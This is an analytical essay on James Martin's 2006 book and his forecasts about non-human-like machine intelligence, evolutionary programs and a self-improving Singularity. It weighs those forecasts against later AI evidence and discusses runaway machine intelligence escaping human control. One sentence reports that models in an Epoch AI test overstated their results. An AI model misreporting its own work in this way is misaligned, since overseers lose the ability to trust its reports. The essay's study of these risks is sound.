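# James Martin's The Meaning of the 21st Century (2006) and its forecasts about artificial intelligence

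## James Martin, his book and the image of the canyon

James Martin (1933–2013), a British writer and consultant on computing, published *The Meaning of the 21st Century* in 2006. The book, subtitled *A Vital Blueprint for Ensuring Our Future*, covers the environment, poverty, war and new technology. Martin argues that humanity's current course is unsustainable, that it must change direction in the first half of the century, and that a far richer civilization is possible if it does. Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects in the book, but its treatment is striking for a general-interest book of that date because Martin expected computer intelligence to improve itself and surpass human intelligence. In 2005, Martin funded the creation of the research school at Oxford that now carries his name.

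### Martin before 2005

Martin read physics at Keble College, Oxford, did his military service and joined IBM in 1959. According to *James Martin obituary* (Campbell-Kelly, 2013), IBM sent him to New York to work on Sabre, the American Airlines reservation network and the first commercial system to process business in real time. His first textbook, on programming such systems, came out in 1965. He wrote more than 60 others for the same publisher over the next 20 years, and eventually more than a hundred books in all. He was an early advocate of computer networks. In an interview, *The Time Is Now* (Santamaria, 2010), he recalled spending Boxing Day 1962 with the president of IBM's international business, who wanted to know whether linking computers by telephone would change the world or whether Martin was talking nonsense.

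His reputation as a forecaster rests mainly on *The Wired Society*. The better date for the book is 1978, though Campbell-Kelly and several other accounts give 1977. The earlier date is the year Martin wrote it, during a year's leave from IBM, according to Williamson's *Dr James Martin* (2013). Open Library's catalogue entry, *The wired society* (1978), lists it as published by Prentice-Hall the following year. The book described a world of networked personal computers, with telecommuting, online commerce and cable "highways", as the Los Angeles Times recalled in *James Martin dies at 79* (2013). It received a Pulitzer nomination, and the seminars he gave alongside it earned him his first million dollars. Ruth Le Pla's review, also titled *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, credits him with a second correct forecast. About ten years after *The Wired Society*, he warned in *Technology's Crucible*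 of Arab terrorists attacking New York.

Martin's record as a forecaster calls for some caution, because obituarists and reviewers list his correct forecasts and nobody seems to have counted the wrong ones across his hundred books. In *The Wired Society*, Martin was also forecasting the future of machines he had helped to build. That is a good reason to trust him on networks, but a weaker one to trust him on topsoil or artificial intelligence.

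According to Campbell-Kelly, Martin began to worry about humanity's future around 1990. By his own account, Martin gave a lecture in Hong Kong on September 12, 2001, that he had rewritten overnight because of the attacks on New York and Washington. The first question from the audience was about an IBM operating system, and he later said that this made him turn from the details of technology to human survival.

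### The book and its versions

Riverhead bought the North American rights in 2004, when the subtitle was still "Humanity's Greatest Challenge". Publishers Weekly reported in *A Guru for the 21st Century* (2004) that the plan was to publish in the fall of 2005 alongside a television series. The book came out about a year late, in August 2006. Eden Project Books published the British edition the same year and a 544-page paperback in July 2007.

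The Meaning of the 21st Century has 24 chapters in four parts. Part 1, "The need for transition", covers resources, population, destitute nations and climate. Part 2, "Technologies of sorcery", has four chapters, on genetically modified humans, nanotechnology, "automated evolution" and the transhuman condition. Part 3, "Through the canyon", opens with the chapter that gives the book its title, then covers corporations, culture and terrorism. Part 4, "The gateway to the future", is about what kind of civilization might follow and includes a chapter on the extinction of the species.

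Martin kept reworking the material, so it matters which text a claim comes from. The blog post *21st Century Thinking* (2016) reproduces extracts from the first chapter of the 2006 British edition. A longer, revised first chapter of Martin's *The Meaning of the 21st Century* has also been reposted on a blog. It is undated, but in it Martin refers to the book's first printing and treats 2010 as still to come. The text is very probably genuine, since the Oxford Martin School's *Public Lecture* notice for one of his talks opens with the same sentence. Martin's short article *The 17 Great Challenges of the Twenty-First Century* (January 2007) is adapted from the book.

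### The canyon

Martin pictures the 21st century as a deep river canyon with a narrow bottleneck in the middle, and humanity as a group of rafters heading downstream. Le Pla quotes the passage from the first edition, so the image dates from 2006. The details below come from the revised chapter.

The current, which stands for the pace of change, especially in technology, gets faster and rougher on the way into the canyon. The canyon walls close in as population grows and the means of feeding it shrink. Water tables fall, farms in poor countries disappear, and new consumer classes in at least 20 countries start eating more meat, which takes a lot of water to produce. By Martin's figures, it takes about a thousand tons of water to grow one ton of grain, and that grain, fed to cows, produces 18 pounds of meat. He estimates that the world uses 160 billion tons more water each year than rain replaces.

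The canyon is narrowest around mid-century, when population peaks at about 8.9 billion and the strain on resources is greatest. Some of the rafters' best equipment arrives in the same decades: nanotechnology, biotechnology, regenerative medicine, robotic factories, cleaner energy and what Martin calls "intense forms of computerized intelligence". Martin thus first presents machine intelligence as a tool for getting through the canyon.

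Martin calls those who were young in the early 2000s the Transition Generation. They have to do the steering and bring everyone through "with as little mayhem as possible". Asked which period of history he would choose to live in, Martin chose theirs over Periclean Athens and Michelangelo's Florence, saying he would like to be a teenager now, provided it was in a country with good schools.

Martin hopes for smoother water beyond the bottleneck, as population slowly declines and people learn to manage the planet. But he also expects a new kind of turbulence there, because technology will be able to alter life and human nature, and "computer intelligence will race far beyond human intelligence". This raises the question of how people stay in control.

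This puts the two great difficulties in a definite order, scarcity first and superior machines second. The order is comforting because humanity meets the machines after some practice at surviving. Martin compares the century to a teenager's driving lessons in a Lamborghini, which end with a Highway Code for powerful technology. But he gives no argument in the chapter for why the lessons should finish before the machines surpass humans, and it is hard to see one, since aquifers run down and microchips improve on different timetables.

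### How Martin forecast

Martin told Newman (2010), in *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure*, that he had no crystal ball and simply looked at the facts and the logical steps that followed from them. The book presents this approach as a method with a few parts.

The main one is the momentum trend, which is so hard to stop that it can be forecast. In the revised chapter Martin also calls these freight-train trends. He counts about a hundred of them in both the 2006 text and the revision, and says that together they form a skeleton of the future. They include population growth, the decline of ocean fisheries and the build-up of greenhouse gases.

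Rising productivity is another, and here he gives numbers. Some economists, he writes, expect long-run growth of about 2.5% a year, which over a century would make a society 12 times richer in real terms. The sum is compound growth:

1.025^100 ≈ 11.8

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the growth rate. Over a century, the factor is about 7 at 2% a year and about 19 at 3%, which is roughly the rate Martin reports for American productivity between 1995 and 2005. He expects China to become 20 times richer, which needs only a little over 3% a year. He thought that robotics and nanotechnology would probably push growth above the economists' figures, but that the new wealth would not come at all unless it took forms that do not wreck the environment. His main point holds at any of these rates. Wealth should grow many times over while population grows by 2 or 3 billion, so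 the means to end extreme poverty ought to exist.

Martin describes Moore's Law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every 18 months. (Moore's original forecast, in 1965, was a doubling every year.) Martin says that Moore's-Law trends are "fundamentally different" from freight-train trends and leaves the explanation for later in the book. One difference may be speed. Something that grows by 2.5% a year takes 28 years to double and is up by 28% after a decade, while something that doubles every 18 months grows about a hundredfold in a decade. A government can plan around the slower change, but the faster kind can turn a curiosity into an industry within two election cycles.

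Martin also discusses surprises, which have to be enormous to change the course of a momentum trend. He thought the September 11 attacks caused only a blip on a few curves, while the First World War ended a whole civilized era. One surprise he thought likely was a flu pandemic in which governments would quarantine people, stop air travel and disrupt international supply chains. Covid-19 was not a flu, but his forecast otherwise holds up well.

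The hopeful part of Martin's method is the leverage factor, a small and politically achievable action with large effects. His standard example, which already appears in the 2006 extracts, is teaching women in poor countries to read, which is cheap and tends to lower the birth rate. The revised chapter adds the eradication of smallpox, in which health workers vaccinated everyone in a ring around each outbreak, and the software of the World Wide Web, which cost little and opened the Internet to everybody. The biggest leverage factor he could think of was a decision by the Chinese government to mass-produce clean cars, solar panels and wind generators at the world's lowest prices.

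Martin's method is of limited help with artificial intelligence because it works by extending the past, and he writes that technology will reach a self-evolving chain reaction "for which history provides no guideposts". He identifies leverage factors for birth rates and carbon, but in the first chapter he names none for machines that improve themselves.

### Where AI stands among the mega-problems

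A box in the revised chapter lists 16 large-scale problems, which Martin calls mega-problems. The first six concern population and natural resources: global warming, population growth, water shortages, dying oceans, famine and spreading deserts. Pandemics come next, then extreme poverty, shantytowns and mass migration. Three more are about violence: terrorists or other private groups with nuclear or biological weapons, religious extremism, and a world war that ends civilization.

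"Runaway computer intelligence" is number 13 on the list, between religious extremism and world war. Martin gives it one sentence, saying that computers will learn to increase their own intelligence until a chain reaction follows "at electronic speed". The only other item mainly about technology is number 15, the risk that scientific experiments wipe out the species, where he draws on the astronomer Martin Rees. The last item is a new Dark Age caused by several of the other disasters together.

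In the first chapter, Martin lists machine intelligence as one danger among many, most of them environmental, social or military. It is number 13, but he was clearly not ranking the dangers by severity, because he says that number 15 may be the worst problem of all, and the least probable.

His general diagnosis fits that majority better than it fits AI. He argues that most of the problems come from bad management and lack of foresight, and that most of the solutions are not technically very difficult. That describes overfishing, but presumably not a machine that redesigns itself. Martin allows two exceptions to his claim about the solutions but doesn't name them, and runaway computer intelligence is an obvious candidate.

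The 2007 article has a different list, and people easily confuse the two. Its 17 items are challenges, meaning things to do, and several are opportunities, such as "Cultivating Creativity" and "Expanding Human Potential". (Le Pla, reviewing the first edition, counted 15 key challenges, so the number changed.) The Singularity, Martin's term for the chain reaction in machine intelligence, is number 12 and the only item whose title has no verb. Martin writes of reversing poverty, defusing terrorism and conquering disease, but this title only names an event, although the text under it calls for technical controls to make machines act in human interests.

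### Testing the bottleneck

Population growth is a fair test of Martin's canyon image, because it is his first example of a trend that can be estimated in advance and because the canyon's bottleneck depends on it. He expected the population to peak at about 8.9 billion around mid-century. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, up from 8.2 billion in 2024. That projection was still standard when Buchholz used it in *Global population growth is slowing* (July 2026).

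On the UN's figures, the population peak is about 16% higher than Martin's and comes some three decades later. The canyon's narrowest point is therefore no longer in the middle. The canyon keeps narrowing for most of the century, and the calm water comes in the 2090s or later, when the Transition Generation will be in its eighties or older. More people for longer also means more demand for food and water, although population size is only part of that. Martin was at least as worried about what a new consumer class of 4 billion would buy.

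The later peak also disrupts Martin's order of events. If the narrows last into the 2080s and computers overtake people before then, the second turbulence would begin inside the canyon, and humanity would have to handle it while the first is still going on.

Martin's number may still be right. The Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reported in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) on a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague in which population peaks at 9.0 billion in 2056. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie suggested a possible peak of 8.9 billion by 2053 in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). These forecasters expect birth rates to fall faster than the UN does, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Martin warned that the peak was uncertain, because a rough enough passage through the canyon would change the numbers. Even so, population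 growth was one of his model "freight trains", and estimates of its peak now differ by about 1.4 billion people and 30 years.

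## The kind of machine intelligence Martin expected

Martin's forecast about computers depends less on trend lines than his population forecast does, and more on his view of what sort of intelligence a computer can have. He called this non-human-like (NHL) intelligence, meaning machine intelligence that works differently from human thought, for example by evolving its own programs. In his 2007 article, Martin described the computer intelligence of the coming decades as "quite different from human intelligence", without using the term NHL. He was using the abbreviation by his 2010 interview with Santamaria.

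Martin distinguished NHL intelligence from an older aim of AI research, which is to build a machine that reasons, talks and sees as a person does. Researchers with that aim judge a machine by how close it comes to a human ability. NHL intelligence is not meant to match human abilities. A program that finds a better turbine blade by testing a million shapes does something no engineer could do, so it would make little sense to judge it by how human it is.

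### Alien intelligence

Martin set out his view of machine intelligence six years before *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, in *After the Internet: Alien Intelligence* (Martin, 2000). According to its Book News summary, *After the Internet* contends that computers no longer merely follow human logic and are developing an intelligence that is radically different from the human kind and "more powerful in its focused areas". Martin was describing machines that were very strong at particular jobs, not necessarily at everything.

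UFO Magazine (2002) quoted a radio interview in which Martin explained the word "alien." He said that almost everything people read about artificial intelligence gave the impression that computers would be intelligent like humans. He saw something completely different evolving, which people would often be unable to understand.

The same article quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the progress of robots to levels of animal intelligence. He likened the robots of the day to insects and predicted mouse-like robots by 2020, then monkey-like ones that learn by imitation, and robots that reason like humans by 2040. Martin thought this kind of reasoning had a massive flaw, because computers do not belong on a scale of animal intelligence.

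Martin gave two reasons why people would lose track of what the machines were doing. Speed is the much weaker one. He said that giant computers were already millions of times faster than the human brain and might become hundreds of billions of times faster. That is fair if he meant how fast a single circuit switches, but the brain makes up for slow circuits by running huge numbers of them in parallel, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil noted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Speed alone also doesn't make a process mysterious. A pocket calculator does long division far faster than any person, yet everyone who learned long division knows what it is doing.

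The better reason is that computers could now learn and evolve without a person writing each step.

### Four techniques

A blog review, *The Meaning of the 21st Century by James Martin* (2008), lists what the book counts as NHL intelligence: evolutionary programs, learning techniques, pattern recognition and data mining. Learning techniques let a program adjust itself from examples. Pattern recognition sorts inputs such as images or sounds into classes. Data mining searches large databases for regularities that nobody had thought to look for. These categories overlap, since a program can learn to recognize patterns while mining data. In all of them, the answer comes from a very large amount of computation, and no expert has to write down the rules beforehand.

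Evolutionary programs are the most distinctive item, and they presumably gave the book's chapter on "automated evolution" its title. An evolutionary program generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. Computerwoche's *Software that learns by doing* describes a version called genetic programming, in which the candidates are themselves programs. The computer starts with many, often thousands generated at random, and most do badly. It combines two of the best to produce a better generation, and repeats this for hundreds of generations without human help.

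The method had already produced results when Martin was writing. Its best-known advocate, John Koza of Stanford, used it to design circuits, antennas and optical systems that matched or outperformed patented designs. His group counted six cases in which genetic programming had duplicated a patented invention of the 21st century, and two in which it had produced something new enough to patent. Koza (2008) argued in *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* that such results had become routine in automated design.

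In 2010, Martin told Santamaria that we would "soon" have NHL intelligence able to breed its own programming software. This is puzzling, because Koza had been breeding programs since around 1990. Martin probably meant a system that breeds the software it runs on, which is a much bigger step.

### Two generations by hand

A toy problem shows how the breeding works. Each candidate is a string of eight bits, scored by its number of ones, so the best possible string is 11111111. The population has four strings. In each generation, the procedure keeps the two highest-scoring strings, copies each once, and flips one randomly chosen bit in each copy.

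| Start | Score | After one generation | Score | After two generations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10110010 | 4 | 10110010 (kept) | 4 | 11110010 (kept) | 5 |
| 01100001 | 3 | 01100001 (kept) | 3 | 10110010 (kept) | 4 |
| 01001000 | 2 | 11110010 (copy of the first, bit 2 flipped) | 5 | 11110011 (copy of the first, bit 8 flipped) | 6 |
| 00010100 | 2 | 01000001 (copy of the second, bit 3 flipped) | 2 | 10111010 (copy of the second, bit 5 flipped) | 5 |

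Three of the four mutations helped. The other lowered a string's score from 3 to 2, and the procedure then discarded the mutated string. The average score rose from 2.75 to 3.5 and then to 5, and the best score rose from 4 to 6.

Progress slows as fewer zeros remain. A string with six ones has two zeros left, so a random flip improves it with probability 2/8, and a copy will take four generations on average to improve. With seven ones, the probability is 1/8 and the average wait is eight generations. The perfect string should turn up within about 12 more generations on average.

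A computer could check all 256 strings of eight bits. There are about 2 × 10^90 strings of 300 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the same procedure still finds better and better strings. It needs to check only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, because each generation starts from the best of the one before.

### Why nobody need know how it works

The procedure only compared scores, without using any idea of why a string is good. This hardly matters in the toy problem, since anyone can see what a string of ones is. It matters more when each candidate is a program with thousands of instructions, scored on how cheaply it runs an electricity grid. The procedure will keep a program that scores well for a sensible reason, and will just as readily keep one that scores well because a tangle of steps happens to cancel out. Useless code also survives, as long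 as it doesn't lower the score.

Engineers can print out every instruction in a bred program and still be unable to say why the program as a whole works. No programmer wrote those instructions, so the engineers can't ask what the programmer was trying to do, as they could with ordinary software.

The physicist Chris Adami encountered this with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete. He let programs reproduce faster if they could read two numbers, and faster still if they could add them. Within six months he had programs that added reliably. Some used obvious methods, but others used ones that struck him as completely insane. Koza has suggested that people look for simple formulas, such as Newton's F = ma, but evolution does not favor them.

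Evolutionary programs are a sound basis for Martin's claim that people may fail to follow machine intelligence, but they work only if somebody supplies a way to score the results. A SpaceDaily article on John Holland, the pioneer of genetic algorithms, credits the method with managing energy distribution and designing aircraft engines, but points out that these are well-defined problems. Nobody knows how to write a score for something as open-ended as consciousness or free will, and even writing one for good legal advice is hard. Evolutionary programs therefore support the idea of an intelligence that is alien and powerful in "focused areas", as Martin put it in 2000. They give much less support to the idea that such an intelligence will overtake people in all areas.

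### The partnership

If computers are good at different things from people, the obvious course is to divide the work. According to the 2008 review, the book's position is that computers do what they have the potential for, and human minds do the rest with the computers' help. In his revised first chapter, Martin predicts that machines will go on taking over routine work, while people concentrate on work that needs human feeling and creativity.

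Martin's favorite technique, evolving designs by computer, can do some of the creative work he reserved for humans. Koza's evolved inventions were not routine work, and two were original enough to patent. Martin himself expected computers that evolve on their own to do "surprising things". His account of NHL intelligence gives no reason to think that creativity is unique to humans, though feeling may be.

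He wasn't consistent about the division either. In his 2007 article he promises an era of extreme creativity with exciting jobs, but a few items later he says that sooner or later "machines will do all the work" and that leisure will be a big issue. By 2011 he expected intelligent supercomputers to raise education levels around the world while working hours fell, according to the Oxford Martin School's (2011) summary of a magazine article. These could be stages of one process, with partnership first and leisure later, but Martin doesn't present them that way.

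In the 2010 interview, Martin added that computers would get better at imitating parts of human intelligence, and that this would help people use "deep" NHL intelligence. In this picture, the human-like part of the system is a kind of interface between the user and the alien part, which does the heavy computation.

He also expected the connection to become physical. The 2007 article predicts that people will link their brains to supercomputers and to nanotechnology devices in or on their skulls, and warns of extreme differences between those who have the technology and those who don't. In 2010 he spoke of "nanotransponders" that would reach brain cells through the bloodstream and communicate wirelessly with the Internet and other people's brains.

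### Uploading, and the contrast with Kurzweil

Martin thought human consciousness was much too subtle and complex to transfer into electronic form. He told Santamaria that some people were talking about moving the brain into a computer to do this, or even to bring back the dead. He counted this among the "nonsense" that surrounds the subject and cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who considers it ridiculous.

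This argument is thin because it relies on an expert's name and an appeal to complexity. Other scientists disagree with Penrose, and Kurzweil's 2005 book has a section answering criticism based on quantum computing in the brain, the kind of argument Penrose is known for. But Martin's rejection fits the rest of his thinking. If computer intelligence is fundamentally different from human intelligence, there is no reason to expect a human mind to run on a computer, and machines can become enormously powerful without anyone copying a brain.

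Kurzweil took nearly the opposite approach. In its fourth chapter, *The Singularity Is Near* proposes obtaining the software of human intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail, model its regions one by one and use what they learned to build machines that match it. The chapter ends with a section on uploading.

The two men were closer on methods than this suggests. Kurzweil's toolkit for AI includes neural networks and genetic algorithms, which Martin would have counted as NHL techniques. In the 2002 article, Kurzweil also described tiny robots in the brain's capillaries that communicate wirelessly with neurons, which is very close to Martin's nanotransponders of 2010. But Kurzweil expected the machine at the other end of the link to have learned to think like its user, while Martin expected that it never would.

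### NHL intelligence and the AI of 2026

The best evidence for Martin's forecast is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It is an evolutionary program in his sense. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each variant, and the highest scorers become the starting point for the next round. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It also produced a scheduling rule for Google's data centers that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

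That rule was short and readable, however, and Google's engineers liked it partly for that reason. AlphaEvolve thus supports what Martin said about evolution, but not his claim that people would be unable to understand the results. Trained neural networks are better evidence for that claim. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a language model by adjusting them little by little to reduce the model's errors. Nobody writes them, and as with bred programs, the result only has to score well. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of one of the company's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

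The writer Kevin Kelly later expressed a similar view in an essay for Edge, arguing that the AIs of 2014 did not think like people and that human thinking is "only one species of thinking".

Language models also provide the strongest evidence against Martin, because their behavior is so human. They learn from human writing and are best known for conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once and then say which was which. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. These models also aren't confined to focused areas. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test built from the work of 44 occupations, and expert graders rated the best model's output at least as good as a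 professional's in just under half of the tasks. Models have improved a good deal since then.

One of Lindsey's examples shows how a model can work in a non-human-like way and still talk like a human. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other computing the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Martin treated method and conversation as a single question, and so did Kurzweil, who expected human-like machines to come partly from copying the brain. Engineers eventually got human-like behavior from an enormous quantity of human text, without first having to understand the brain. People now work with these machines every day, as Martin hoped, but they do it by typing and talking.

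## The Singularity: Martin's argument, timing and warnings

Martin expected evolving, non-human-like programs to go beyond solving engineering problems and start improving themselves, setting off the chain reaction he called the Singularity. *The canyon and the singularity* (2007), a blog post by an early reader of the book, places the Singularity at the far end of the canyon. In this reading, humanity either gets through to the Singularity or falls back into a dark age.

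Martin made the argument in a sentence or two at a time. In the revised first chapter, he writes that computers will become able to increase their own intelligence, and that a chain reaction "at electronic speed" will follow, eventually running as fast as the circuits do. In the 2007 article, he adds that they will become more intelligent "at a rapidly accelerating rate", with each gain bringing the next one sooner.

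### Good, Vinge and Martin

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, published this reasoning in 1965, about forty years before Martin's book. *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008) quotes the passage. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event its popular name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He also argued explicitly that superhuman intelligence would create still more intelligent successors in less and less time.

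Good's machine has to beat people at everything before the explosion starts. Martin's kind of machine intelligence seems to need much less, because a program good only at improving programs could start improving itself. But he didn't stick to this view. In 2010, Newman reported that Martin subscribed to the theory, and the version she described was Good's, in which a machine first outdoes humans and then builds a machine better than itself.

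A narrow program won't necessarily evolve into a more intelligent one. Tommi Vilkamo, commenting on Wood's post, pointed out that an evolving system becomes more intelligent only if intelligence helps its members survive and reproduce. In an evolutionary program, the candidates that score well survive. Engineers can score an antenna by its signal, but to breed better intelligences they would need a way to score intelligence. A poor score would give them programs that are only good at the test. Martin doesn't explain in any of these short statements where the score would come from.

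### Does each gain speed the next?

The claim that each gain speeds the next carries most of the weight, and a simple illustration (not Martin's) shows how fragile it is. Suppose the first improvement takes two years and doubles the speed of research. The next one then takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

An endless series of improvements fits into four years. This is the runaway case.

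Now suppose that each improvement also takes three times as much work as the one before. Since each improvement only doubles the speed of research, the intervals between improvements grow from 2 years to 3 and then 4.5. Progress slows down even though the machines are still improving themselves.

| Work needed for each improvement | First four intervals, in years | Time for ten improvements |
|---|---|---|
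| The same as for the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times the last | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years |
| 2 times the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
| 3 times the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years |

The pace of improvement depends on whether the work needed for each improvement grows faster than the speed of doing it. When the two grow equally, improvements arrive at a steady pace. If each one also multiplies ability by the same amount, the result is ordinary exponential growth, which need not be dramatic. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner unimaginably rich.

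Martin titled one of the book's appendices "The chessboard of growing computer power", presumably after the story of the grains that double on every square. Doubling at fixed intervals doesn't show that the intervals will shrink. The chip industry has had a mild form of Martin's feedback for decades, because engineers have long designed each generation of chips on computers built from an earlier one, but the doubling time did not get shorter. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's Law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

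A good reply on Martin's behalf is that human researchers take decades to raise and train, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a program. If the researchers are software, getting 18 times as many would mostly take money and electricity.

If the intervals between improvements kept halving, the 27th improvement would take about one second. No chip factory works at that pace, so growth this fast would have to come from software. Software can contribute a lot. Wood cites a calculation by Geordie Rose, of the quantum computing company D-Wave, that a 2007 supercomputer running the 1977 algorithm would need ten years to factor a 75-digit number, while a 1977 Apple II running the 2007 algorithm would need three. But a new program has to run for a while before people or machines can tell that it is better than the last, and training a large AI model takes weeks or months. Martin's chain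 reaction could therefore be very fast by historical standards and still be far slower than "electronic speed".

### "Decades from now"

In the 2007 article, Martin dates the Singularity only to "sometime decades from now". He gives no year in the revised first chapter either, but he says that computers will race past people after the canyon, which means after about 2050.

His other forecasts fit this timing badly. In 2010 he told Newman that within 30 years machines would do 80% of today's jobs better and more cheaply than people, which means by 2040, a decade before the canyon's narrowest point. Machines that good would presumably do a fair amount of programming, so it is hard to see what would delay the Singularity until the population had peaked.

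Vinge and Ray Kurzweil were more willing to name years. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity would occur in 2045.

The later date rests on a calculation that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has reconstructed. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 computations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s, when the world would be spending about $10^12 a year on computing. One year's purchases would then come to

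(10^12 / 10^3) × 10^17 = 10^26

which already equals the whole human race. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10^26, so at the same spending a year's new machines would outdo all human brains a billion times over. Kurzweil put the Singularity at this second point. His sum gives a date for the hardware, and he relied on reverse-engineering the brain for the software.

Kurzweil has kept to 2045. According to the publisher's text for his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), AI will surpass human level by the end of this decade, and people will connect their brains directly to it by 2045. Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean this merger, whereas Vinge meant the arrival of superhuman intelligence and what follows from it. Martin's chain reaction is closer to Vinge's event, and on that comparison Martin's forecast was more cautious by up to several decades and harder to prove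 wrong.

### Before the bottleneck?

Recent evidence suggests that Martin's caution was misplaced. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR reports on time horizons, meaning how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

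METR's first study, in March 2025, had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in the most recent models. Martin's argument predicts shrinking intervals, but they don't show that AI caused the acceleration, since companies also greatly increased their spending and computing power over the same years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Mainly because of that estimate, all the update's forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

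However, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested something close to the step that would start the chain reaction. Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. A model that can complete long tasks may therefore still be poor at inventing better ways to build models, and self-improvement needs both abilities.

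Epoch AI's result is a reason to doubt 2027, but it gives little reason to expect the Singularity after the canyon's bottleneck. Even if the forecast is twenty years too early, the Singularity would still come before mid-century. If the bottleneck is instead placed at the United Nations' projected population peak in the 2080s, the forecast could be off by half a century. So Martin probably had the order of events backwards. The teenagers of 2006, his Transition Generation, are now in their thirties, with most of the canyon still ahead of them, and they already face the second kind of turbulence along with the first.

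### How dangerous did Martin think it was?

In the revised chapter, Martin lists runaway computer intelligence as one of the mega-problems, separate from "risks to Homo sapiens' existence", which he connects with scientific experiments. He makes the same separation in the 2007 article, where the Singularity is challenge 12 and the danger is that ever faster change will overwhelm people once it is "totally out of control". Challenge 13 is existential risk, which Martin defines as risk that could terminate the species. His example is the release of a dangerous genetically modified pathogen.

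By 2010 he was more cheerful. "It's exciting, I don't feel scared," he told Santamaria when she asked about the Singularity. He accepted that there might be an explosion of intelligence beyond anything humans could understand or control, but he did not believe the "doomsday view" of most writers on the subject, in which intelligence runs away very suddenly. He still called the Singularity inevitable, but he expected "numerous transitions, which will occur in different areas at different times".

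These statements can mostly be reconciled. In all of them, Martin describes the danger as loss of control and does not say that machines might exterminate people. Separate transitions also fit his view that computer intelligence is strongest in focused areas, since each area could have its own chain reaction. His position still shifted, because a single chain reaction at electronic speed is a different forecast from a staggered series, and "I don't feel scared" is an odd thing to say about a mega-problem.

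The idea of separate transitions is also less reassuring than Martin made it sound, because one of the areas is AI research. Unlike a program that transforms drug design, one that transforms AI research would speed up the transition in every other area. The transitions would then happen close together, much like the sudden event he had dismissed.

It is harder to explain why he left machines out of existential risk, since he knew people who would have included them. For the film of the book, Martin interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom on human extinction scenarios. Bostrom's institute, part of the school that Martin funded, was working on how to give a superintelligent machine what Newman called a "friendly goal system". Perhaps Martin pictured machines overwhelming people by changing the world too fast, rather than by pursuing aims of their own. His 2007 wording fits this reading, since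 he described the "change" as out of control.

### Rees's fifty-fifty

Martin took his estimate of the danger to humanity as a whole from the astronomer Martin Rees. In the revised chapter, he writes that Rees rates the odds of Homo sapiens surviving the century as "no better than fifty-fifty", and he repeats the figure in the 2007 article. The notice for a talk Martin gave at Microsoft also opens with this figure and presents his plan as a way to improve the odds.

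But Rees's odds were about civilization. The subtitle of his 2003 book *Our Final Century* asks "Will Civilisation Survive the Twenty-First Century?", and a collapse that kills a tenth of humanity could end a civilization without bringing the species close to extinction. Martin knew the difference, because he warns in the same chapter that civilization may not survive even if Homo sapiens does. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that humanity doesn't get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. Ord's figure is also a personal judgment, but it is a third of the figure Martin applied to the species.

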